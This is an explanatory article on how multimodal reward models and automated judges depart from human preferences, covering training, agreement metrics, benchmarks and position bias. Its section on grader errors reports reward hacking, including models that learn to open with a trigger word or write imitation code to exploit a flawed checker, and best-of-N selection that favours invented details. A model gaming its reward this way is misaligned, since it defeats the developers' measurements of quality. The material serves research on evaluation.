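# How multimodal reward models and automated judges depart from human preferences, and how they are calibrated

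## How automated graders stand in for human judgment

Automated graders are systems that score or compare the outputs of AI models in place of a person. Developers use them because people are slow and expensive to ask, and because testing or training a model calls for far more verdicts than a team of annotators can give. Most graders are either reward models or judges. A *reward model* is a model that its developers have trained on preference data to give an output a score. A *judge* is a general language model or vision-language model that someone has prompted to score or compare outputs. (A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text.)

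Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a case in which an automated grader disagreed with people. The question was "What is this park called?", asked about a photograph of a park bench. Answer A said that the name is not visible. Answer B gave a name and falsely claimed that it was inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose A, but a vision-language model given the same image, question and grading criteria chose B. When the researchers asked the model the question directly, it correctly answered that the image does not show the name.

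### Preference pairs and reward models

The two answers and the annotators' choice of A form a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. The label's meaning depends on what the annotators were told to look for. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) told annotators to put honesty first. Annotators chose the response with fewer hallucinations, meaning claims that the image or real-world knowledge does not support, and compared helpfulness only if the two tied. Under these instructions, they would choose A in the park bench example without comparing helpfulness, because B invents a name. The team collected 10,000 such labels for $3,000.

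Some "human preference" datasets contain labels from automated graders. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to pick the losing response for much of its new data, and small checking programs for mathematics. A reward model trained on such labels also learns the grader's errors.

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a finished vision-language model. Its last layer normally turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers replace it with a layer that outputs a single number. Sun and colleagues computed this number from the state at the last token of the response, while Zang and colleagues averaged over all tokens. Zang and colleagues also trained only the language part of the model and the new layer, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. In *BaseReward*,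 Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) got clearly better graders by using two new layers instead of a single linear one.

Training then rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the probability that one item beats another. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

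The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores the honest answer 1.5 and the invented name −0.5. The difference is 2, so the model gives the human choice a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −2, the probability is about 0.12, and the loss is about 2.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, and the strength of the adjustment to the score difference is proportional to one minus the probability of the human choice. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points therefore produces an adjustment about seven times as strong as a pair that it ranks correctly by 2 points.

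This loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the park question would not change it. A score of 1.5 therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The loss also contains no term for why people preferred A. The model can lower it by using any feature that tends to separate preferred from rejected responses in the training data, whether or not the annotators cared about that feature.

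### Judges and grading formats

A judge needs no preference training of its own. Its user writes a prompt containing the question, the responses and a rubric, and the model answers in text. The standard template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is instructed to disregard the order and length of the answers, and to write a short explanation before giving a verdict of A, B or tie. Users can change the criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new labels and new training. Readers can also inspect the judge's explanation.

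A judge can explain its grade and still fail to apply knowledge it has. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Failures fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first wrote its own solution in a separate step, without seeing the candidates, and was then given that solution as a reference. The park-bench judge also has the relevant knowledge, but the candidate answers interfere with its use.

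Graders also differ in the form of the verdict:

- *Pointwise* grading scores one response alone. A judge might give the honest answer 4 out of 5 and the invented name 2.
- *Pairwise* grading chooses between two responses shown together, sometimes with a tie allowed.
- *Ranking* puts a whole batch of responses in order.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) set up all three formats for responses about images, and *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses them. In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Pointwise grading needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that absolute scores may drift when the judge model changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that pairwise verdicts, by contrast, can overstate the evidence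 for a difference in quality when the pointwise scores are almost the same. A standard reward model combines the two formats by learning from pairs and then scoring each response alone.

The distinction between reward models and judges has also become less clear, because some developers train a vision-language model on preference data to write out which response is better, often after reasoning about it. Zhang and colleagues trained several designs on the same data and found that the reasoning grader did clearly better on coding and safety. They still built their own system around the simpler design that outputs a single number, partly because it takes much less compute to run during training.

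### From text to images

Reward models for text came first, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that shaped the early chatbots. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues made a systematic case for prompted judges, reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, traces those that score generated images to systems such as ImageReward and HPS, both from 2023. That same year, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model for answers about images, which they describe as the first successful use of reinforcement learning from human feedback for vision-language models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* then tested prompted judges on image tasks from ten domains, including charts and mathematics. Early in 2025 Zang and colleagues wrote that public multimodal reward models were still scarce.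 Later that year Zhang and colleagues listed several major vision-language models whose developers had each adopted a different grading scheme. MiMo-VL had two reward models, one for text-only questions and one for multimodal tasks.

### Three uses and two kinds of error

Developers use graders to compare systems, to select the best of several responses to a prompt, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. How much an error matters depends on the use and on whether the error is random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the two for graders that mark answers right or wrong. Random error is independent of the question and the response once the true verdict is fixed. Systematic error depends on what the question and the response contain. For graders that give scores, one can write

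score = human value + systematic error + random error,

where the systematic part might be, for instance, half a point extra for any answer that names the park.

Consistent verdicts are weak evidence that a judge is free of systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, both in production use, that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but still showed severe position bias, meaning their verdicts depended on the order of the responses.

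To compare systems, evaluators combine an automated grader's verdicts into an average score or a win rate over many prompts. Random errors largely cancel in the average, and using four times as many prompts halves the random error that remains. Systematic errors persist however many prompts are used, unless they favour both systems equally. Suppose people prefer system X's answer on 520 of 1,000 prompts and system Y's on the other 480, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of the prompts. If its 50 errors fall at random, X loses about 26 wins and gains about 24, for a total of 518. If all 50 favour Y, perhaps because Y invents more detail, X drops to 470 and the ranking flips, even though agreement is still 95%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) discusses work by Dorner and colleagues, who showed that judge bias can disturb rankings in this way even when accuracy is high.

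Random error still matters on short tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a single run over 100 questions contains about 14 wrong pairwise outcomes, and that a majority vote over 11 runs reduces this to about 5. But voting only helps with errors that differ between votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes in juries of identical Qwen3 judges, so a majority vote can correct little. Using different judges reveals the shared error more easily than it removes it. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models ranked first on MT-Bench, depending on which of five judges graded them. On a second benchmark, with rubrics written for its domain, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, so the severity of the problem varies by benchmark.

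In **best-of-N selection**, a model generates N responses to one prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Random errors in the scores don't average out, because the procedure selects an extreme score. The result is a winner's curse, in which the top score reflects luck as well as quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes this effect in systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best, and the same arithmetic applies here. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is expected to score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If half the variance in the scores reflects real quality, the winner's expected quality is only 0.77 standard deviations above the average, so selection still helps, but by half as much as it appears to.

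That holds as long as the scores of good and bad responses are about equally spread out. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a competition between the upper tails of the two groups. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 4, an incorrect answer is about seventeen times as likely as a correct one, and a large enough sample will include such an incorrect answer.

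*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a larger N, the number of answers the grader chooses from, can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose a model invents a park name in 5% of its answers, and the grader always scores those answers highest. The chance that the chosen answer contains an invented name is 56% when N = 16 and 96% when N = 64.

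In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, the grader's scores serve as rewards, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Many algorithms also sample several answers to the same prompt and reward each one based on how its score compares with the group's average, so an error that raises every score in the group equally cancels out.

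Random grader errors in this setting mostly slow training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives this result for graders that accept or reject answers. Let J be the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. As long as J is above zero, training reaches the same end point as with an error-free grader, only more slowly. A grader that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has J = 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as many steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found the result broadly right, with exceptions. Random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicted only a delay.

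Systematic errors can do much more harm, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered the checker to accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

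The exact figures for sums will not transfer to human preferences, which have no checkable answers. The mechanism needs only a feature that the grader scores too highly and the model can easily produce, such as a confidently stated invented name. Sun and colleagues encountered a version of this in their first experiments, where the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers of the model it was training. In response, they gave the reward model written captions of the image to check the answers against. Over-optimisation means pushing up a grader's score until quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls.

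### What counts as a failure mode

A *failure mode* of a grader is a systematic departure from human preference that can be traced to a feature people did not intend to reward. A single disagreement does not qualify, since annotators also disagree with one another. Rewarding a surface feature is not always a failure either, because people often do prefer longer or more detailed answers. The grader fails to the extent that it rewards length or detail more than people do, or rewards detail that is false.

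A wrong verdict usually has several possible causes, so tracing it to one feature requires changing the input and running the judge again. The judge that chose the invented park name may have favoured the answer in second place, the longer answer, or the more specific one, or it may hardly have used the photograph. An evaluator can swap the two answers, pad the honest one to the same length, or remove the image, and see whether the verdict changes. If the judge still picks B in either order and at equal length, but switches to A once the false name is removed, it was rewarding the name.

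## What agreement with human preferences measures

To show that a grader departs from human preferences, an evaluator has to measure how often the two agree. There are several ways to measure agreement, and the same grader can look good on one and mediocre on another. The result also depends on who supplied the labels and how the evaluator handled cases where the labelers disagreed.

### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

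*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of preference pairs on which the grader picks the response that people preferred. A reward model picks a response by giving it the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

Raw agreement can flatter a grader when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and an annotator compare systems A and B on 100 prompts, and each picks A 70 times. They would often both pick A even if the judge chose its 70 prompts at random. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

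κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 80 of the 100 prompts, κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each had picked A only 50 times, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If each had picked A 90 times, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be slightly negative.

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by shuffling the responses. When the preferred response comes first in exactly half of the pairs, chance agreement is 50% no matter how often the judge picks the first response, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 75% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.50.

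Ties make agreement figures harder to interpret. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, compared its judge with three annotators, one each for English, Korean and Chinese. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. The judge and the annotators gave different verdicts on 67 of 292 comparisons (77% raw agreement). In 47 of those, they differed only on whether the gap was large enough to count as a win, and in the other 20, or 7% of all comparisons, they picked opposite winners. The judge's error rate is therefore 23% or 7%, depending on whether a disputed tie counts as an error. Because each language had only one annotator, there is no way to tell how often a second person would have disagreed with the first.

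For graders that give scores or rankings, evaluators often use a *rank correlation* such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of items that the grader and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks four captions as people do except for swapping two neighbours, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ignores the size of the scores, so a judge that gives every caption one point too many can still have a tau of 1. The extra point doesn't change the order of a leaderboard, but it can push a response over a pass mark.

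*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used tau to compare a jury of language models with three annotators who had rated the relevance of summaries. The jury's tau with the annotators' average rating was 0.70. Individual annotators' tau with that average ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, so the jury did better than two of the three, even though each annotator's own ratings were part of the average. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.39 to 0.46, so the "human" ranking averages three quite different orderings of the summaries.

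### How close graders come

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, from 2024, as the first benchmark to test vision-language models as judges. The models it tested are long out of date, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. VL-RewardBench followed late that year, with response pairs on general questions, hallucinations and reasoning. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on it of 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.8% for GPT-4o. Several open models scored well below 50%, one at 29.6%, which means they chose the wrong response more often than random guessing would.

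*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025) is a broader test of 5,211 triplets, each containing a prompt with an image, a chosen response and a rejected response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for the best score, 72%.

Most of that score measures correctness. Only 654 of the triplets, about one in eight, record which response people preferred when both were correct or both were incorrect. Most of the others pair a right answer with a wrong one. For short questions about images, the labels come from the answer keys of existing datasets. A test of social bias shows a photograph of a person, asks a question such as whether the person is rich or poor, and counts "unclear" as the right answer.

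Performance on the preference pairs can differ a lot from the overall score. GPT-4o did best on the pairs with 69.0%, but Llama 3.2 90B was close behind at 68.4%, though it was nine points behind overall. The reward model that Jin and colleagues trained scored 70.5% overall (leaving out the toxicity items), close to the best judges, but only 58.4% on the preference pairs. A grader chosen by its overall score could therefore predict preferences poorly.

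Yasunaga and colleagues also had to take steps to get their annotators to agree. In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told annotators to consider only major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. For comparisons between responses, the team dropped examples where the three annotators gave three different verdicts or where most saw a tie. The agreement in the finished dataset therefore partly reflects the instructions and the selection of examples.

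*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks. Each judge is given every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count towards its accuracy.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
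| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

Hu and colleagues summarize the scores as 75–80% for Gemini 3 Pro and 66–75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with over 90% for humans. These scores date from January 2026, so newer judges may well do better. Taking the majority of nine verdicts from the same judge raised the score by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini judges tested and did not raise it for Qwen3-VL.

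A judge's accuracy also depends on whether the outputs in a pair come from the same model. In the text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs whose images came from two different models, but on only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. The first figure is the relevant one for a developer comparing two models. Best-of-N selection compares outputs from a single model, so a developer using the judge for that should expect lower accuracy than the headline figure.

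### How filtering widens the gap

The size of the gap between 75–80% and over 90% depends a lot on how Hu and colleagues selected the pairs, so it is an imperfect measure of how far judges fall short of people. In the three tasks that involve generating images, they applied two filters.

The first filter removed pairs that were easy for judges. Nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, which meant 17 or more of the 18. The second filter removed pairs that divided people. Three annotators rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, and the team dropped it if their ratings were more than four points apart, if the average was too close to the middle, or if the majority vote was a tie. About half of the annotated pairs survived, and on those the annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time.

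An invented example shows what the two filters do together. Suppose 1,000 unfiltered pairs are of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | Number | Judge agrees with the label | Another person agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 400 | 98% | 98% |
| Clear to people, hard for judges | 300 | 75% | 95% |
| Disputed among people | 300 | 55% | 60% |

Over all 1,000 pairs, the judge scores 78% and the other person 86%, a gap of 8 points. After the filters remove the easy and the disputed pairs, the same judge scores 75% and the same person 95%, a gap of 20 points.

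So the figure for humans comes from pairs on which people mostly agree, and the figures for judges come from pairs that are hard for judges. Neither estimates the agreement rate on ordinary prompts. The filtering is useful because easy pairs hardly distinguish one judge from another and disputed pairs have no clear right answer. Still, when people clearly prefer one of two images and the choice is not trivial, the best judge tested picks the other about a quarter of the time.

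The first filter could also have biased the comparison between judges. All nine models used for filtering appear in the results, but Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest, was not one of them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can introduce bias, but argue that using nine varied judges and a 90% threshold keeps it small. The reasoning task gives their argument some support, because it did not use this filter and Gemini 3 Pro still led by more than nine points. However, that task labels responses differently. The preferred response had the correct answer and reasoning in which all three annotators found no major error, so the task tests whether judges recognise sound reasoning. Judges also leaned towards responses containing images in this task.

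### When people disagree

Benchmarks can drop disputed pairs, but graders used in practice still have to score them. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves by siding with the majority. The parity with human experts that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is therefore weaker evidence of human-level judgment than it sounds.

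People sometimes disagree across groups but agree within them. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 626 items on food, fashion and architecture, half showing American subjects and half mainland Chinese ones. Each item pairs a generated image with a question that asks for an evaluation, such as how good some food from a convenience store looks. People in the United States associate such food with low quality, whereas many in mainland China see convenience stores as a reliable source of fresh meals. Five annotators from each country answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

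Annotators agreed well within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and counts larger gaps between ratings as greater disagreement, was 0.86 for the American group and 0.74 for the Chinese group. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical item. Both groups recognised what the images showed, since their placements of the American and Chinese subjects on a scale of cultural origin nearly matched, but they disagreed about how good the things were.

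A single "human" label would hide differences between groups of annotators. If American annotators rate an item 1.5 and Chinese annotators rate it 4, the pooled average is 2.75. A judge that rates the item 3 is 0.25 points from that label, but 1.5 points from the American rating and 1 point from the Chinese rating.

Lee and colleagues tested six judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and describe two failures:

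- The *calibration failure* is that the judges hardly use the bottom of the scale. Only 6–16% of their ratings were 1 or 2. On the 213 items that the American group rated 2 or lower, the judges went that low at most 24% of the time.
- The *orientation failure* is that the judges default to one group's norms. On Chinese images, their ratings were on average 0.94 points from the Chinese group's and 1.83 points from the American group's. Prompts that told the judge to adopt an American persona reduced the tilt, but five of the six judges still stayed closer to the Chinese ratings.

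Giving the judges five rated examples did not solve either problem. The judges used the top of the scale more often but the bottom no more than before. On Chinese images, their ratings moved further from the American ratings, even when American annotators had rated the examples. The country of the judge's developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

The evidence for the calibration failure is strong because it rests on a count of ratings. This failure also explains much of the apparent tilt. The researchers chose many of the items because the two groups disagreed about them, and the Chinese group usually gave those items higher ratings. A judge that never rates below 3 will therefore be closer to the Chinese ratings on these items, whatever its view of Chinese culture. The case for a separate orientation failure depends on the tilt that remains after calibration is fixed, and the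 prompts fixed it only partly. Even the strongest American persona raised the share of low ratings on those 213 items to only 22–27%, so some of the remaining tilt may still come from the missing low scores.

The correlation of −0.12 is also specific to these selected items and provides little evidence of how often Americans and Chinese disagree in general. Ten annotators are a small sample, and all of them knew both cultures well, which probably made the groups more alike. A check with 30 pairs of real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern. The practical point still holds because it requires only one set of items on which two internally consistent groups disagree. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.27 with the group it matched better, using a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more. Agreement between the two human groups was below zero. Lee and colleagues note that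 the judges exceeded this level by agreeing more with one group than the other, and they recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

### Separate criteria and stated preferences

People can also disagree because they weigh qualities differently, and the same person can prefer one response for some qualities and the other for others. In one item from the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, the task is to retell a comic panel for a blind audience. Response A is more complete and follows the instructions. Response B has more visual detail but gets the colours of the characters' shirts wrong. Annotators preferred A for completeness and accuracy, and B for its use of the picture. A single overall label would have recorded only the winner, without these separate preferences.

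The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 labels, each for a single criterion, with five criteria for open-ended tasks and five for reasoning tasks. Three annotators judged each pair on one criterion at a time, and their agreement (average kappa) was 0.72 on open-ended tasks and 0.81 on reasoning tasks. People can evidently agree on individual criteria even when the overall choice involves a trade-off. At least two criteria pointed to different winners in 69% of the open-ended prompts and 87% of the reasoning prompts. The researchers deliberately kept pairs with such conflicts, so these shares can't be used to estimate how common the conflicts are elsewhere.

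Xiong and colleagues lead with the finding that the best judge, o4-mini, got every criterion right on only 32.8% of open-ended prompts and 53.2% of reasoning prompts. These scores make the judge look less accurate than it is, because a single error counts the whole prompt as wrong. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini was right on 69.7% of single criteria, and each prompt has 3.3 labels on average. If its errors were independent, it would get every label right on about 30% of prompts, which is close to the reported 32.8%.

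A more informative measure is how often the judge picks the right response on both criteria when two criteria favour different responses. Random guessing would score 25%, and a judge that always names the same winner for both criteria would score zero. On open-ended tasks the best judge, GPT-4o, scored 44.9%. Some judges' choices depended little on the criterion they were given. UnifiedReward, which its developers fine-tuned on overall preferences, scored 8.4%, compared with 17.3% for the model it started from. Training on overall preferences does not always lower the score, since another judge fine-tuned this way, R1-Reward, rose slightly from its starting model's score to 20.4%.

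Jin and colleagues let the user state the preference in words. Each of the 3,725 pairs in their benchmark comes with a criterion written by an annotator, and the label records which response is better by that criterion, or that the two are tied. The pairs cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 76.7% when ties were excluded and 66.5% when they were included. Even with a written criterion, human labels conflicted often enough that the team discarded 15% of the pairs that had passed an earlier check.

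The team also trained a reward model that takes the stated preference as part of its input. It reached 65.4% accuracy with ties included, compared with 58.7% for a version trained without any stated preferences. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.3% on text responses to text prompts but fell slightly on generated images, from 59.1% to 58.4%. The first model also had about a quarter more training data, which may account for part of the difference. GPT-4o wrote the stated preferences used in training and other models checked them, so they may not resemble what real users would ask for.

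### Is one overall label a sound target?

These results are evidence against treating an overall label as a measure of human preference in general. The label depends on who the annotators were, what they were instructed to value, and which disagreements the researchers removed. A judge that matches it 80% of the time may do very badly by one group's standards or on one criterion, and readers can't identify that group or criterion from the accuracy figure.

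There is still a good case for keeping the overall label. A system that returns one answer has to choose among candidates, and reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. If annotators label each criterion separately, someone must still decide how to weigh, for example, accuracy against completeness. If the developer sets those weights, the developer's preferences replace the annotators'. An overall label lets annotators make the trade-off while looking at the actual responses. It can also reflect qualities that no one thought to list as criteria.

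Labeling cost also matters. The annotators for Xiong and colleagues worked 289 hours, or about 12 minutes for each label that was kept. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per overall label. The two tasks were very different, and the 12 minutes includes three annotators per pair and much discarded work, but a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of labels could hardly afford the slower method.

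The overall label is therefore a reasonable target for a grader that has to make a decision, provided its developers say whose preferences it represents and how annotators were told to make trade-offs. The honesty-first instructions from Sun and colleagues are one example. Criterion labels are more useful for diagnosis, and a few hundred can show that a judge with good overall accuracy misses invented details.

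Developers can also preserve more information by recording the votes behind an overall label. Suppose two of three annotators prefer answer A. If a reward model trains on the majority label alone, its loss keeps falling as it scores A further above the other answer, just as it would for a unanimous pair. If it trains on the vote share, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of two thirds, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69. Three votes are only a rough estimate of a population's preferences, and developers would also have to record which group each vote came from to distinguish a random split from one between groups.

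## Position bias

A judge comparing two responses has position bias if its verdict depends on which one it reads first. Suppose the park-bench judge picks the invented name when that answer comes second, but picks the honest answer when the order is swapped. It has chosen the second answer both times, so its verdicts are weak evidence of which answer is better. Position bias affects pairwise grading and ranking but can't arise in pointwise grading.

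*Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge names the same winner after the two responses are swapped. On the remaining pairs, evaluators look at the *direction* of the bias, or whether the judge favours the first or second response. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) score direction from −1, for a judge that always picks the first response, to 1, for one that always picks the second. They treat a tie in both orders as consistent. If the judge calls a tie in one order and picks the first response in the other, they count the pair as leaning towards the first.

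Low position consistency doesn't prove position bias, because judges also change their verdicts at random. If a judge picks response A 80% of the time in either order, two of its verdicts on the same pair will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A swap test would then show a consistency of only 68%, even though order has no effect.

Evaluators can separate position bias from random changes in verdict by sending the identical prompt several times. Shi and colleagues measure *repetition stability*, the share of verdicts that match the judge's most common answer to a prompt, averaged over prompts. When the response order is swapped, random changes produce "first both times" and "second both times" equally often, so a lopsided split suggests position bias. An even split doesn't rule it out, since a judge may favour the first response on one task and the second on another. Shi and colleagues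 saw such reversals within single judges.

### Measurements on text

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues made a deliberately hard test from pairs of very similar answers, which they produced by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. All three tended to favour the first answer, Claude-v1 on 75.0% of pairs. Claude-v1's bias was partly a preference for a name, since renaming the assistants in the prompt raised its consistency to 56.2% and made it tend to favour the second answer instead. All the judges called a tie when the two answers were identical.

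*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that the order of the responses could change evaluation results significantly, and proposed a prompt that asks for the explanation before the verdict. Earlier templates asked for the verdict first. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation then came too late to inform the verdict. The researchers also sampled several scores per response instead of one.

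Newer judges vary widely in position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset, with the sampling temperature set to zero to keep random variation low. The table shows the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the summaries.

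| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | Chose first both times | Chose second both times | Winner in one order, tie in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs. In 794 of those, it chose whichever summary came second, which random variation cannot explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more consistent. Its choice depended on order in 142 pairs, and it chose whichever summary came second in 68 of them.

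All three leaned towards the second response, whereas the 2023 judges leaned towards the first. The direction of the bias can also differ between judges on the same test. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark of paired audio clips, Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip, while SpeechJudge favoured the second and was 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer came second. An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction for each judge.

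The SummEval test prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, and reasoning before the verdict might have reduced the effect. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position barely affected models when they reasoned at length first, and that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters generally had the worst bias. But those results come largely from multiple-choice questions. For pairwise judging, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme order effects without written reasoning.

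### Why close pairs are worse

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models. Position bias was strongest when the two answers were close in quality, and answer length affected it only weakly. Judges with similar overall consistency often failed on different pairs, and the pairs judges disagreed on were the most prone to position bias.

The finding about quality is plausible, but part of it follows from how the study measured quality. The study had no outside measure, so it used the judge's own verdicts. A candidate gets one point for each pair it wins in both orders and half a point for each tie or inconsistent pair. The quality gap is the distance between the candidate's average score and 0.5. If a candidate wins 60 of 100 pairs in both orders, loses 20 in both orders, and ties or gets inconsistent verdicts on the other 20, its average is 0.70 and the gap is 0.20.

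Under this definition, every inconsistent pair moves the gap towards zero, and the gap can never exceed half the position consistency. A judge that is consistent on 40% of pairs therefore cannot produce a gap above 0.20, however different the candidates are. Some of the correlation between small gaps and low consistency thus follows from the definition itself. Shi and colleagues chose the measure to avoid discarding pairs of comparable quality, which is a fair reason, but human ratings of the answers would have given a cleaner test.

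### Pairs that include images

Far fewer researchers have measured position bias on pairs that include images. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), for example, treats it as a bias inherited from text-only judging and tests other biases instead.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026) give the most detailed measurement in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* They showed five judges a source image, an editing instruction and two edited versions, and asked which edit was better. Swapping the two edits reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts, while repeating the identical question reversed only 1.0–10.5%. Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest rate in both tests, so random variation accounts for a small part of its reversals under swaps. All five judges, and a sixth tested separately, reversed their verdicts more often under swaps than under repeats.

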